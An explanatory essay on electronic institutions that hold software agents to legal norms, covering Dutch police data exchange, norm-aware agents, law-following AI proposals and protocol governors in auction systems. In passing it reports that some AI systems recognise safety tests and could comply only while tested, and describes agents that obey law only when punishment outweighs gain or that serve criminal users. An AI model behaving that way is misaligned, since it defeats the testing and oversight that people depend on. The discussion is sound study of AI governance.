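# Electronic institutions: enforcing legal norms on autonomous software agents

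## Software agents, legal norms and electronic institutions

An electronic institution is a software environment that programs built by different people must use to interact, and that holds them to explicit rules. The idea grew out of auctions, where the rules are few and the auction house writes them. Some researchers then applied it to the harder problem of getting programs that choose their own actions to obey human law. *Autonomy vs. Conformity* (Aldewereld, 2007), a doctoral thesis at Utrecht University, presents a framework for such institutions, with Dutch police and judicial data as its case.

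### The police data case

The thesis was part of ANITA (Administrative Normative Information Transaction Agents), a project that began in 2002 and brought together lawyers and AI researchers from Groningen, Utrecht and Leiden. In another ANITA thesis, *Privacy en politiegegevens*, Koelewijn (2009) describes the project's aim as using software agents to regulate the electronic exchange of police data in a legally sound way. The Netherlands then had 25 regional police forces and one national corps. Each regional force ran a criminal intelligence unit, which relied largely on tips from informants, and investigators often needed information held by a unit in another region. Under the ANITA plan, a software agent would request the information for the investigator, and an agent acting for the other force would decide whether to grant the request.

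That second program can fail by withholding data that should be available, as human officers already did. *Outline of a Multi-agent System for Regulated Information Exchange in Crime Investigations* (Dijkstra, Bex and colleagues, 2005) describes police departments as very reluctant to share investigation data even where the law allows it, and gives a respectable reason for this. In the departments examined, about 80 per cent of the information on serious crime came from informants, and a suspect who hears a telling detail in an interview may work out who supplied it. But the reluctance went beyond protecting informants. The Netherlands Court of Audit had reviewed police information exchange several times since 1985 and found it inadequate each time, and Koelewijn reports cases in which officers, unsure what a broadly worded ground for refusal meant, turned down requests they should have granted.

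The program can also fail by passing on data it should have withheld. For example, it might leak an informant's name or send a citizen's file to someone with no right to read it.

Dutch law did not allow a designer to avoid the worse of these failures by making the agent cautious. Section 14 of the Police Registers Act, the statute then in force, obliged an officer with access to a police database to supply whatever another officer needed for his duties. Section 13a permitted the holder of data on serious crime to refuse, or to attach conditions, where his own duties made that necessary. Koelewijn cites the Act's explanatory memorandum, which ruled out privacy as a ground for refusing a colleague inside the police. Privacy law instead limited how long a force could keep data and set a closed list of who could receive it. An agent that declined every request touching on someone's private life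 would therefore have had no legal ground for doing so.

Dijkstra and colleagues illustrate the exchanges they envisaged with two invented dialogues, which police officers assured them were realistic. In one, an agent asks another region's agent for all its information on the explosives trade. The responder refuses because disclosure may endanger an investigation. The requester replies that this may be true in general but not here, because the matter is of national importance. The responder then offers the information on condition that it goes to no other officer, and the requester accepts. Two years later, in *An Implementation of Norm-based Agent Negotiation*, Dijkstra, Prakken and de Vey Mestdagh programmed the responder's side of such a conversation as a step towards a field test. Their agent sends the data if it has a duty to share them and refuses if it has a duty not to. If sharing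 is lawful but would harm its own force, the agent looks for a condition that would remove the harm and makes a counteroffer, or refuses if it finds none.

Each of these agents carries its own copy of the law and its own region's interpretation of it, which no other agent can inspect. If one region reads section 13a too generously, or if "national importance" is a bad argument that happens to persuade, the two agents could reach an agreement that satisfies both but breaks the statute, and neither would have any reason to notice. Aldewereld started from this problem. Agents that decide by local norms need an external check of the result against the law that binds them all.

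### Agents, open systems and norms

A software agent is a program that pursues goals for a user or owner and chooses its own actions. Vázquez-Salceda (2008), in *Norms and Electronic Institutions for Behaviour Regulation in Distributed Systems*, uses a standard definition by the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, which requires "flexible, autonomous action". "Flexible" means that the program reacts to events, takes the initiative and interacts with other agents. According to Koelewijn, the word "autonomous" caused some confusion inside ANITA because lawyers take it to imply a free human will. The computer scientists meant only that the program can act without a person triggering each step. Agents in this sense are now consumer products that send messages and buy things for their users.

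An open system is one that agents built by different parties may enter, so nobody controls or can inspect all of them. In *Modeling Agent Institutions*, Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues explain that the operator of such a system does not know in advance which agents will join or when they will leave. It also does not know their goals, cannot control how they make decisions, and cannot count on them to comply. The institution must therefore treat each agent as a black box, known only by its inputs and outputs. Noriega goes further in *Regulating Virtual Interactions*, assuming nothing about a participant's rationality, abilities or intentions except that it can communicate, so the participant could equally be a person.

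An institution can forbid agents from sending certain messages, but it cannot forbid intentions because it has no access to them. It also cannot rely on a builder's word that an agent is law-abiding, since the builder may be mistaken or dishonest, or may change the program later.

ANITA was only a partly open system. Every user was to be an authorised police officer, and Dijkstra and colleagues wanted the agents to be reasonably cooperative by design. The state could in principle have ordered all the forces to run one approved program, but Koelewijn records that by 2009 the ministry had spent more than ten years trying and failing to give them a common information system. Since the regional forces would not share a database, they were unlikely to accept a common agent. The black-box assumption therefore seems right to me even here, though more because of police politics than computing.

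A norm is a statement that someone must, may or must not do something. Section 14 is an obligation and section 13a a permission, while the promise to pass the explosives file to nobody else creates a prohibition. Most norms also carry a condition. For example, the duty to supply data holds only if the other officer needs them for his work. Many carry a deadline, which is especially important for a machine. Dijkstra and colleagues mention a holder who offers data provided that the requester destroys them after use. Without a deadline, a requester who still has the file can always reply that he is not finished with it. Adding "within thirty days" fixes the moment at which an undone duty becomes a breach.

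Agents can break norms, unlike ordinary program constraints. Software designers have tended to overlook this. Koelewijn, following the computer scientists John-Jules Meyer and Roel Wieringa, observes that specifications often just exclude illegal behaviour, and so leave open what the system should do when it occurs anyway.

### What an electronic institution borrows from human ones

In Blanes, on the Catalan coast, fishing boats unload their catch at an auction hall. Staff set out the boxes in the order the boats reached port and label each with its weight, variety and quality. An auctioneer starts at a high price and rapidly calls out lower ones until a buyer says "mine". The buyer pays the auction house before taking the fish, and the house keeps a commission and pays the fisherman. In the 1990s researchers turned this procedure into a computer system called Fishmarket, in which software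 agents could bid, and Noriega presents it as the model from which the general idea of an electronic institution came.

The auction hall already has the parts that such an institution needs. It has roles, so a rule applies to whoever is buying rather than to a named person. It permits only certain interactions: while the price is falling, a buyer can take the box, and anything else he does has no effect. Its rules attach consequences to words and gestures, so a single word commits the speaker to a purchase. The house also enforces the rules by checking a buyer's credit before letting him bid.

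Economists use "institution" for the rules that constrain behaviour, as distinct from the firm or office that runs them. Designers of electronic institutions adopted that usage, though Noriega admits that they often apply the word to the running software as well. They also expect the same benefits from institutions as economists do. Koelewijn lists four from Aldewereld's thesis: participants are less uncertain about one another, misunderstand one another less, can foresee how a dealing will end, and have fewer possible actions to weigh. Having fewer options makes an agent's decision easier but also leaves it less freedom to decide well, a tension to which the title of the thesis refers.

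The auction had to change when it moved into software. Programs react faster than people, so the designers had to adapt the auction clock. Two agents with the same buying strategy could bid identically and halt the auction, so the electronic hall needed a way to break ties. A later system, MASFIT, connected the software to real auctions in several ports at once, and a buyer could send a team of agents to bid in all of them under a shared plan.

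The software could not enforce some of the hall's rules. The auction depends on fishermen bringing their catch to the hall instead of selling it privately, and on each box containing the fish its label describes, but no bidding protocol can guarantee either. Noriega notes that arrangements for bringing goods to the hall usually rest on contracts and other legally binding devices, so the electronic rules still depend on ordinary human law.

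The fish auction is an easy case in other respects. The auction house makes its own rules, can make them as exact as it likes, and sees every bid. None of this is true of police data. Parliament writes the rules in language meant for people, and much of what matters happens after the data have left the system.

### Three designs and the questions that divide them

There are three main ways to hold agents to a legal norm:

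- **Rules built into each agent.** The builder writes the norm's effect into the agent's own program, so that a properly built agent does not break it.
- **Protocols that admit only lawful moves.** The institution offers visiting agents a fixed set of procedures, checked in advance against the law, and makes any other action impossible within its walls.
- **Explicit norms backed by detection and sanctions.** The institution stores the norms as data that people and programs can read, leaves agents able to break them, and watches for violations and responds to them.

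Enforcement here means any way an institution secures compliance, although some of the literature uses the word only for detection and sanctions. Aldewereld prefers explicit norms with active enforcement, arguing that fixed procedures take away too much of the agents' autonomy. Fornara and colleagues note that an electronic market may need to block every forbidden move, while a forum for resolving conflicts may not. A single institution can also block some acts and punish others.

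Which design suits a given law depends on five questions, and the police case raises all of them.

Any attempt to turn the statute into norms that a machine can check involves interpreting the law. Section 13a lets an officer refuse where refusal is "necessary" for his duties, but no field in a police database records necessity, so somebody has to decide which facts will represent it.

How much work a change in the law causes was a practical question for ANITA. In *Politiële gegevensverwerking en Privacy*, the project's main legal study, Kielman (2010) records that a new Police Data Act replaced the Police Registers Act on 1 January 2008. That was within seven months of the date on Aldewereld's thesis.

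The institution may be unable to detect a violation. It can log the message in which an agent promises to keep the explosives file to itself, but not a later telephone call in which the officer behind that agent reads the file to a colleague. The other invented dialogue has the same weakness. The requester obtains data on a suspect by promising to use them only for statistics, but he uses them in his own office, where the institution has no messages to log.

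Koelewijn describes Aldewereld's sanctions as a kind of penalty points. These points deter an agent only if its program gives them weight, which an institution cannot determine if it treats agents as black boxes. Blocking a move does not depend on the agent's preferences, but the agent may look for another way to reach the same goal.

Noriega counts allocating blame for breaches among the basic tasks of any institution, human or electronic. This is easy in an auction hall, where a buyer has a name and a line of credit. It is harder when a police software agent hands over an informant's details after losing an argument with another agent. Those who might be to blame include the officer who typed the query, the force that ran the responding agent, the programmer who wrote its policy and the operator of the institution that let the message through.

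## The case for building the rules into each agent

The best reason for building the law into each agent is that it can prevent harm that a penalty cannot undo. For example, a built-in rule can stop an agent from sending an informant's name to the wrong person, whereas a sanction applies only after the name has been disclosed.

The design also has practical advantages. If every visiting agent obeys the law by construction, the institution needs no monitor. A force could test a responding agent on thousands of invented requests before giving it access to real files. An institution's rules apply only inside that institution, but an agent built to refuse to send a citizen's file to an outsider will also refuse by email, or in another institution that has no such rule.

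O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue most strongly for building the law into agents that work for government. They imagine a prison warden who deceives medical staff into withholding a prisoner's treatment. Under American law the prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person, the staff did not know, and the state may be immune. When penalties after the event are this weak, the law has to rely more on prevention. They also expect less need for policing, because a state that can trust agents to obey has less reason to investigate them and so intrudes less on their owners.

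The strength of this case depends on how the builder puts the law into the agent. The builder can write it as ordinary code, give the agent explicit norms to reason about, or train a language model to follow it.

### Law that disappears into code

In design-time compliance, an analyst turns the statute into requirements before the program exists, and a programmer writes code that meets them. For Dutch police law, the limit on keeping data becomes a routine that deletes each record on a set date, and the closed list of recipients becomes a lookup table. The finished program contains the time limit and the table, but no record that they came from a statute. This approach, called hard-coding, suits a closed list, which needs little interpretation, much better than it suits the word "necessary" in section 13a.

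In *A Normative Framework for Agent-Based Systems*, López y López, Luck and d'Inverno describe such systems as static, meaning that the designers define all the norms in advance and the agents always comply. They accept that such agents have a place in societies that need total control.

Testing before release is most convincing here. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to bring law into the design of AI systems, distinguishes formal guarantees of compliance from probabilistic ones. A short program with fixed rules is a good candidate for a formal guarantee, because a tester can in principle follow every path through the deletion routine and show that no record is kept past its limit.

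But the proof only covers the requirement as the analyst wrote it. If the analyst misread the statute, the agent will consistently break the law, and a police lawyer who reads the program will find no rule to compare with the Act. When the Act is amended, programmers must find every line that depended on the old rule. The agent also cannot give a legal reason for a refusal. It can report that the recipient is not in the table, but not why only listed recipients are allowed.

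Design-time compliance therefore requires every builder whose agent takes part to know all the relevant norms beforehand, interpret them correctly and want to obey them. A single ministry that wrote all the police agents might meet these requirements, but the designers of an open institution could not assume that every builder would.

### Agents that reason about norms

A norm-aware agent keeps the norm as data and consults it when deciding what to do. The ANITA responder is a simple example, and it never knowingly breaks a duty it has found. Other researchers wanted agents that could decide for themselves whether to obey. López y López and colleagues credit Castelfranchi and others with recognising the need for this by 2000. They complain that most systems were nevertheless built on the assumption that agents would obey, which left unexplained why an agent with its own goals would comply.

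In their framework, every norm has goals, the agents it addresses, the agents who benefit, the context in which it applies, any exceptions, and the rewards and punishments attached to it. In a prohibition, the goal is a state to avoid. For example, the promise to show the explosives file to no other officer addresses the requesting agent and benefits the force that supplied the file. It applies while the requester holds the file, and the state to avoid is another officer seeing it. An exception might be a court order, and the punishment might be that the supplying force ignores the requester for a month.

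The agent then goes through these steps:

1. **Adopting the norm.** The agent checks that the norm addresses it, that it has not adopted the norm already, and that a recognised authority issued it. It also needs a reason to stay in the institution, which it has if it can still achieve its important goals despite its new duties. It then stores its own copy of the norm.
2. **Recognising that the norm applies.** The agent compares the norm's context with what it believes about the present situation. The norm is active if the context holds and no exception does. An agent that does not know it is holding the explosives file will miss the norm altogether.
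3. **Looking for conflict.** The agent works out which of its current goals it would harm by complying.
4. **Deciding.** It accepts or rejects each active norm.
5. **Revising its goals.** If it accepts the norm, it adds the norm's goals to its own and drops any that stand in the way. It also drops goals that the reward will achieve for it. If it rejects the norm, it gives up whatever the punishment will put out of reach.

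The framework allows different ways of making the decision in step 4. The one that López y López and colleagues work through in detail is a "pressured" strategy, in which only the threat of punishment moves the agent. Call the goals that compliance would hinder N, and the goals that punishment would hinder P. They set out four cases, which reduce to one test if an empty set of goals has zero importance. The agent complies only when

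importance(P) > importance(N).

Suppose the requesting agent gives a weight of 5 to helping a colleague who wants the file and 8 to keeping the other force's cooperation. It keeps its promise because 8 is more than 5. If the punishment were a formal reprimand that hindered none of its goals, P would be empty and the agent would break the promise. It would reject the norm even if compliance also hindered none of its goals, because both weights would be zero and it complies only when the punishment's weight is greater.

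For simplicity, the model assumes that punishment always follows a violation. A commercial builder would be tempted to multiply the punishment by the chance of getting caught, and the agent would then behave worst where the institution cannot see it. Even without that change, a pressured agent acts lawfully only where someone will punish it, so it lacks this design's attraction of lawful behavior wherever the agent goes.

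López y López and colleagues argue that agents should be able to break the law. Violation is sometimes justified, they say, because norms conflict and designers cannot foresee everything. For example, the requesting agent might promise to keep the explosives file to itself, then learn from the file that a colleague is about to walk into the building where the explosives are. Most people would want the agent to break its promise, but it could not if the rule were hard-coded.

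An agent can also take norms into account earlier, while it is still forming a plan. Panagiotidi (2014), in *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, translates norms into formulas about sequences of events and gives these to the agent's planner as restrictions on the plans it may produce. She demonstrates the method with traffic laws. Such an agent can look for a lawful route from the start, instead of choosing a route and finding out at the junction that the turn is illegal.

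The builder matters as much here as with hard-coding, though less obviously, because the builder sets the weights. If the builder gives the other force's cooperation a weight of zero, the agent will go through the same five steps and still break the promise. The builder must also use a notation for norms that matches the institution's. Keeping the agent and the institution in agreement would require an approach that suits both the agent's reasoning and the institution's monitoring, and Panagiotidi observes that little existing work suited both.

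### Language models that follow the law

O'Keefe and colleagues build their proposal on language models' ability to read statutes without translation into a formal notation. They argue that earlier legal scholars imagined hard-coding a small, fixed set of rules because those scholars assumed computers could not interpret law written for people, and that AI progress has undermined this assumption. O'Keefe had sketched the idea in a 2022 post, *Law-Following AI 1*, which defined a law-following AI as one designed to comply rigorously with some set of human laws, using legal methods of interpretation and assuming that the laws apply to it as they would to a person.

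The 2025 article describes an agent that is loyal to its user but only within the law. It refuses illegal orders and won't use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. To do so, it must find the laws that apply, reason about them, keep track of changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. Under this proposal, the agent need not obey every law perfectly and might sometimes take a legal risk. The priority is the core of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law.

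O'Keefe and colleagues would also have the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critique of the proposal, points to Spain's "entities without legal personality" as a legal analogue. O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection that an agent is only a tool by imagining a knife that could detect that it was about to be used in a murder and retract its blade. Nobody blames an ordinary knife for a stabbing, they argue, but it would be reasonable to require this one to retract its blade.

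They contrast this agent with the "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but obeys the law only when breaking it would do its user more harm than good. They compare the henchman to a drug smuggler who carefully keeps to the speed limit. It closely resembles the pressured agent that López y López and colleagues described twenty years earlier, except that its user is a criminal.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect agents that will break the law for their users to sell, because every legal constraint limits what an agent will do for its user. Better engineering will not solve the problem by itself. An agent that reliably does what its user intends will break the law if the user intends that, and developers cannot yet guarantee even this much reliability. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want legislation that bars agents from high-stakes government roles until they reach a minimum score on a test of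 whether they follow the law. They are unsure what to require of private companies, but suggest that developers might at least have to disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably.

Kolt and colleagues propose something broader, which they call "legal alignment". They treat compliance with the law as a minimum standard for good behaviour. They would also use lawyers' methods of interpretation to apply the vague principles that developers write for their models, and borrow legal structures such as an employee's duty to ask for clarification. Their main argument is that law has more legitimacy, because legislatures make it in a process that is, at least ideally, public and accountable, while a company largely decides for itself what its model should value.

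They acknowledge that the designer still has much to decide. An agent could follow the law where its servers, its developer, its user or the people it affects are located. It could read statutes by their wording or by their purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whose interpretation should count. An agent that relies on its own may act on eccentric conclusions. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind governments never come before a court.

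Developers had already taken some steps towards building legal rules into AI systems. In February 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave, required them to comply with applicable laws. Kolt and colleagues still conclude that current AI systems are not generally designed to comply with the law. A lack of legal skill no longer seems to be the obstacle. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report that GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, and that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. But a good exam answer on fraud shows only that a model can recognise fraud. Kolt and colleagues point out that most legal tests of AI measure this kind of ability, not whether an agent obeys the law while doing something else.

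Agents built on language models also store rules differently from older agents. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) describes a traditional knowledge-based system as a "glass box". Its developers can add a rule that stays until someone changes it, and they can trace each step from the rule to a conclusion. A language model is a black box whose knowledge is spread over billions of numerical weights. An instruction in its prompt lasts only for that session. Retraining changes the weights, but it is expensive, and nobody can locate the rule in the model afterwards.

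Bădică and colleagues call the older systems brittle because they fail on any question their rules do not cover. A language model can use the whole request to interpret a word like "necessary" in section 13a, but its interpretation may change the next time, or be plausible but wrong.

This weakens the argument from testing. Because a model's answers vary, a test shows only how often it complied in the trials, which is weaker evidence than the proof available for a deletion routine. Kolt and colleagues add that developers have an incentive to game published tests, and that some AI systems recognise when they are undergoing a safety test. Such a system could comply during the test and misbehave afterwards, which is the failure the test was meant to detect.

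Successful enforcement would also cause problems. Participants in the workshop noted that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they approve of, such as traffic laws. If agents applied European data protection law to every transaction, they would enforce rules that are now rarely enforced, with effects that legislators may never have intended. An agent might also learn that men commit more violent crime, and then refuse a man a request that it would grant a woman.

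With a language model there is no longer a single builder to trust. One company trains the model, another may write its instructions, and a user gives it orders. Building in law-following works only if the training holds up when the other two tell the model to break the law. O'Keefe and colleagues improve on design-time compliance by not assuming that everyone involved means well. They assume instead that a state can compel these people, but some builders will be outside its reach.

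### Can an institution count on norm-aware agents?

Vázquez-Salceda and his colleagues consider norm-aware agents desirable but not essential, because an open institution cannot rely on them. Vázquez-Salceda also supervised Panagiotidi's thesis, so he evidently thought such agents were worth building.

The claim is right about what an institution may assume, and language models have not changed that. Most visiting agents may now be able to read a rule in plain Dutch or English, which makes norm-awareness easy to achieve. But a henchman can read the rules as well as any other agent, and the institution still cannot tell which kind it has admitted.

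"Not essential" is too strong for some institutions. An institution that blocks every unlawful move can admit agents that have no knowledge of norms, but one that relies on sanctions needs the agent or its owner to understand them. If an agent cannot connect a lost privilege with the act that caused it, the penalty will change nothing unless the owner notices and alters the program. And once the explosives file has left the system, the institution cannot block or punish misuse it does not detect. Any remaining restraint has to come from the agent that holds the file or the officer it acts for.

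The claim also depends on the system being open. In a partly open system like ANITA's, a ministry that controlled admission could have accepted only tested agents. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a similar check on a larger scale, with government agents refusing to deal with any agent that lacked an ID showing it had passed a law-following test. An institution could then rely on visiting agents to some extent, but only because it had checked them before admitting them.

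## The case for allowing only lawful moves

If every action has to pass through an institution's own software, the institution can stop agents from breaking a rule without having to tell henchmen from honest agents. An online shop, for example, does not need to know whether a customer is honest, because it will not deliver goods until the customer has agreed to pay by card.

Grossi, Aldewereld and Dignum (2007), in *Ubi Lex, Ibi Poena*, use online shopping to explain regimentation, which is making a forbidden action impossible inside the institution. To the agent, as they put it, a regimented norm is just a fact. They cite a 1993 chapter by Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot, *On the Characterization of Law and Computer Systems*, for the term. In a passage quoted in *Normative Systems*, Jones and Sergot make the broader claim that law and computer systems are, at the right level of abstraction,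 the same kind of thing, a set of interacting agents whose behaviour we can usefully regard as governed by norms. But the designer of a software environment can often make a violation such as speeding impossible, whereas a legislature can usually only punish it.

### ISLANDER and AMELI

The best-known tools for building such institutions came from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute near Barcelona. ISLANDER is a language for specifying an institution before any agent joins, and AMELI is the platform that runs the specified institution. *Communicating Open Systems* (d'Inverno, Luck and colleagues, 2012) formally describes the underlying model, which has four main parts.

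- **Roles.** A role is a standard pattern of behaviour, such as buyer or auctioneer, that any agent taking it on must respect.
- **Messages.** Agents interact only by sending messages. In the notation of García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies*, a message gives the type of speech act (such as "inform" or "ask"), the sender and its role, the receiver and its role, the content and the time.
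- **Scenes.** A scene is a meeting with its own protocol, which the designer draws as a set of states joined by arrows. Each arrow carries a message, and sending that message moves the scene to the next state. A market can run several copies of its auction scene at once.
- **Links between scenes.** Agents move from one scene to another only along set routes. A buyer who has not registered has no route to the auction.

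Agents restricted to sending messages can still act, because a message can carry out an action. d'Inverno and colleagues point to correspondence chess, where a player moves a piece by posting a description of the move. In their auction, the auctioneer's announcement that a box is sold likewise triggers the transfer of money from the buyer's account.

When AMELI runs the institution, it assigns each visiting agent a governor, a program belonging to the institution that handles all the agent's communication with others. The governor passes on a message only if the protocol allows that message in the current state. The agent still chooses which of the allowed messages to send and fills in details such as a price. The designer prohibits a message in a given state by leaving it out of the protocol there, which *Constraint rule-based programming of norms for electronic institutions* calls an implicit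 prohibition.

### One round of an auction

Suppose an auctioneer is selling a box of hake by the falling-price method used in Blanes. The price starts at €30 and drops by a euro at a time. Agent A has €20 of credit and agent B has €100. A simplified protocol for the round could look like this:

| State | The auctioneer may send | A buyer may send | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The box's description and opening price | Nothing | Price falling |
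| Price falling | The next lower price | "Mine", if the current price is within its credit | Bid received, once a buyer has made a valid bid |
| Bid received | "Sold", with the buyer's name and the price | Nothing | Closed |
| Closed | "Next box" | A request to leave, if it owes nothing | Waiting |

Agent B sends "mine" before the auctioneer has opened the round. The waiting state has no arrow for that message, so B's governor discards it before it reaches the auctioneer. When the price reaches €24, agent A sends "mine". There is now an arrow for the message, but only if the bidder's credit covers the price. A has €20 of credit, so its governor stops the bid and the price keeps falling. At €22 agent B bids again, its governor passes the message on, and the scene moves to "bid received". If A now sends "mine" as well, the message is out of turn and A's governor discards it.

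García-Camino and colleagues record the messages an agent attempts separately from those that count as legal. The institution can then discard a failed attempt and can also punish the agent for it.

They also point out that a designer could easily make the mistake of letting agents leave the auction room at any time, even before they have paid. In their example, a buyer with 3,000 in credit agrees to buy a car for 1,200. The institution then records that the buyer must pay and may not ask to leave the payment scene.

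One half of that record is easier to regiment than the other. A governor can block a request to leave, but it cannot make the buyer send the payment. The institution has to pay on the buyer's behalf, and Grossi and colleagues suggest that it could take a deposit on entry or have the buyer sign a contract giving it that power. That works for money, but in the police case the institution could send an unlawfully withheld file itself only if it had access to the force's own database. A governor could stop a responding agent from sending a file to the wrong person, but it could not make the agent send one. Regimentation therefore helps much less with the forces' reluctance to share.

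### Deriving a protocol from norms

A governor ensures that agents follow the protocol, but the protocol itself may be unlawful. In *Verifying Norm Compliancy of Protocols*, Aldewereld and colleagues (2006) distinguish enforcing a protocol from checking that it is lawful, and complain that other researchers had usually overlooked the second task.

Turning norms into procedures is hard because they are different kinds of statement. Grossi and Dignum, in *From Abstract to Concrete Norms in Agent Institutions*, explain that a norm states what ought to be the case, while a procedure describes only one way of bringing something about. Many procedures can satisfy the same norm. *Designing Normative Behaviour Via Landmarks*, from the same Utrecht group, therefore uses landmarks as an intermediate step between the two. A landmark is a state that every lawful run of the protocol must pass through,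 and a negative landmark is a state that no lawful run may reach.

The worked example concerns two police regions. Region A is investigating a suspect, X, and thinks region B may be investigating him too. X has contacts among corrupt officers, so A cannot simply ask what B knows about him, because the question would reveal the investigation. Three norms apply:

1. The two parties must know each other's identity before they interact.
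2. Each must confirm that the other already knows about the suspect, without leaking that information, before they exchange anything about him.
3. They may not share information about people who are not suspects.

The first two norms require one thing, ρ, to be true before another, δ, happens. In a logic that describes all the possible futures of a system, such a norm becomes

O(ρ ≤ δ) ≡ ¬E(¬ρ U (δ ∧ ¬Viol)).

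In words, there is no possible future in which δ happens while ρ is still undone and no violation occurs. The third norm is a prohibition:

Fρ ≡ AG(ρ → Viol).

This means that in every possible future, there is a violation whenever ρ is true. The designer then keeps only the futures without violations, in which either δ never happens or ρ came first. The police norms thus produce four positive landmarks in two ordered pairs: authentication before interaction, and confirmed knowledge before the exchange of information. The negative landmark is a state in which the regions have exchanged information about somebody who is not a suspect.

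The resulting protocol has 15 steps. The regions first exchange signed certificates, and A decides whether to continue. They then use a method devised by Wouter Teepe to prove what they know. Each region combines its information about X with a random challenge from the other and sends a scrambled digest of the result. The receiver can recognise the digest only if it already holds the same information. If both regions pass, each tells the other everything it knows about X.

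The designer checks the protocol by matching landmarks with the protocol's states. The states matched with positive landmarks must be reachable from the start, and at least one must be a final state, so that the protocol achieves something. No reachable state may match a negative landmark. A stricter version of the check also requires the matched states to follow the landmarks' order.

This test is weaker than the idea of a landmark suggests. Even the stricter version checks only whether a run can pass through the required states in order, not whether every run must. If a programmer added a shortcut from authentication straight to the exchange of information, the test result would not change, because the original route would still be there. Yet any run that took the shortcut would break the second norm. Checking the original formulas against every possible run would catch the error.

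The third norm has a different weakness, because none of the 15 steps looks up whether X is a suspect. The protocol passes because the designer matched no state with the negative landmark, so the result depends on an assumption about whom the regions will discuss.

### Proving that a protocol complies

*Verifying Norm Compliancy of Protocols* takes a stricter approach, treating the protocol as a computer program and proving two things about it. The example is a procedure that a doctor follows to find out whether a patient can donate organs. The first property is safety:

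start ∧ □Norms → □¬violation.

If the norms hold when the protocol begins and continue to hold, no violation ever occurs. The proof assumes no violation at the start and shows that no step introduces one. The donor procedure has more than thirty labelled steps, but most only choose between branches or record a conclusion, which leaves eleven to examine. In the first, the doctor checks whether the patient meets the criteria for donation. The relevant norm obliges doctors to establish death before removing an organ. Nobody has removed an organ at this point, so the step cannot break the norm.

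A program that loops forever doing nothing would also be safe, so the second property, liveness, requires the protocol to achieve its purpose:

start ∧ □Norms → ◇(end ∧ goal).

Here the protocol must eventually end with the doctor knowing whether the donation can go ahead.

A large set of norms may conflict so badly that every possible run contains a violation. *Designing Normative Behaviour Via Landmarks* acknowledges that no compliant protocol exists in that case. In *Norm Consistency in Electronic Institutions*, Esteva, Vasconcelos and colleagues developed a computational check for whether an institution's norms rule out compliant behaviour in this way. It is much better for a designer to find such a conflict before the institution opens than for a police officer to find it during an investigation.

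### Why prevention is attractive

Only a design that combines a proven protocol with a governor guarantees that every visiting agent will keep to the norms covered by the proof, whatever its builder intended and however badly they programmed it.

Like a rule built into the agent, a governor acts before anyone is harmed. It also means the institution does not have to judge motives. A bid may arrive out of turn because of a slow connection, a programming error or an attempt to disrupt the sale. To fine the bidder fairly, the institution would have to decide which, but the governor discards the message in every case. The institution also does not have to guess what an agent cares about. Grossi and colleagues, who mainly study how to design sanctions, admit that nobody can guarantee that a sanction will have the right effect on every agent that might join.

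They also show that sanctions create more rules to enforce. If players at a chess tournament can make illegal moves, the tournament needs a referee. The referee may fail to notice or to act, so it needs a committee to annul badly refereed games, and the committee may fail too. They summarise this in a formula, where S is the set of norms to implement:

Implement(S) = Enforce(S \ Regiment(S)).

Any norm that the designer does not regiment (make impossible to violate) has to be enforced, which requires further norms about checking for violations and reacting to them. Regimenting every norm removes this need. For example, chess software that refuses illegal moves does not need a referee. This advantage is smaller in an electronic institution than at a human tournament, because the designer can normally program a reliable referee.

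These benefits depend on the forbidden act being a message that the institution carries. Grossi and colleagues give tax as an example of something that nobody can regiment, so authorities have to look for evasion and punish it.

### The autonomy objection

Aldewereld objects in his thesis that confining agents to fixed procedures severely reduces their autonomy. He, Dignum and colleagues make the same complaint about the systems of their day in *Operationalisation of Norms for Electronic Institutions*. Noriega, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Sierra, three of the six people who wrote that paper, also co-wrote *Communicating Open Systems*, so some of the design's developers shared the concern.

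An agent that cannot bid out of turn has lost nothing its owner was entitled to, so a loss of autonomy is not always serious. The objection matters more when a protocol rules out something lawful, or something unlawful that a sensible person would still want done. Fixed procedures make this likely because they block everything the designer did not include. A missing arrow may reflect a legal prohibition or a designer's oversight, and the governor blocks the move in either case.

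The police protocol has this problem. Suppose region A learns that X plans to kill a witness in region B tonight, and B has never heard of X. B cannot prove that it knows about him, so the protocol halts and A's agent has no permitted message that would carry the warning. A human officer would phone B, and section 14 of the Police Registers Act might well have required him to, since officers there needed the information for their duties. A protocol could therefore provably comply with three norms and still force an agent to break a fourth.

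Regimentation can also cause more trouble than the violations it prevents. Grossi and colleagues imagine a postal service that wants to rule out the delivery of damaged parcels. The courier would have to wait while each recipient opened the parcel and checked the contents. Deliveries would be slow, and every recipient would have to be at home. Most customers would probably rather claim compensation for the occasional damaged parcel.

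They also argue that violations can be useful in themselves. One of their examples, a chess player who makes an illegal move to distract an opponent, is a weak case for allowing violations. Their point about reputation is better. If agents can cheat, a clean record gives others some reason to trust them. But good behavior that a governor enforced is no evidence of how an agent will treat a confidential file elsewhere.

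Defenders of regimentation reply first that the agents keep more freedom than the objection implies. In the model of d'Inverno and colleagues, each agent decides when to speak, what to say, which activities to join and which role to adopt, within the limits of the protocol. This reply works well for an auction, where those are most of the decisions that matter, but it does not help the witness.

Another reply is to fix the landmarks and leave the steps between them open. *Designing Normative Behaviour Via Landmarks* suggests that agents might adapt a protocol while using it, or negotiate a new one, as long as the result is lawful. Agents could then cope with some situations the designer had not foreseen. They still could not warn region B, because confirming B's knowledge of X is itself a landmark.

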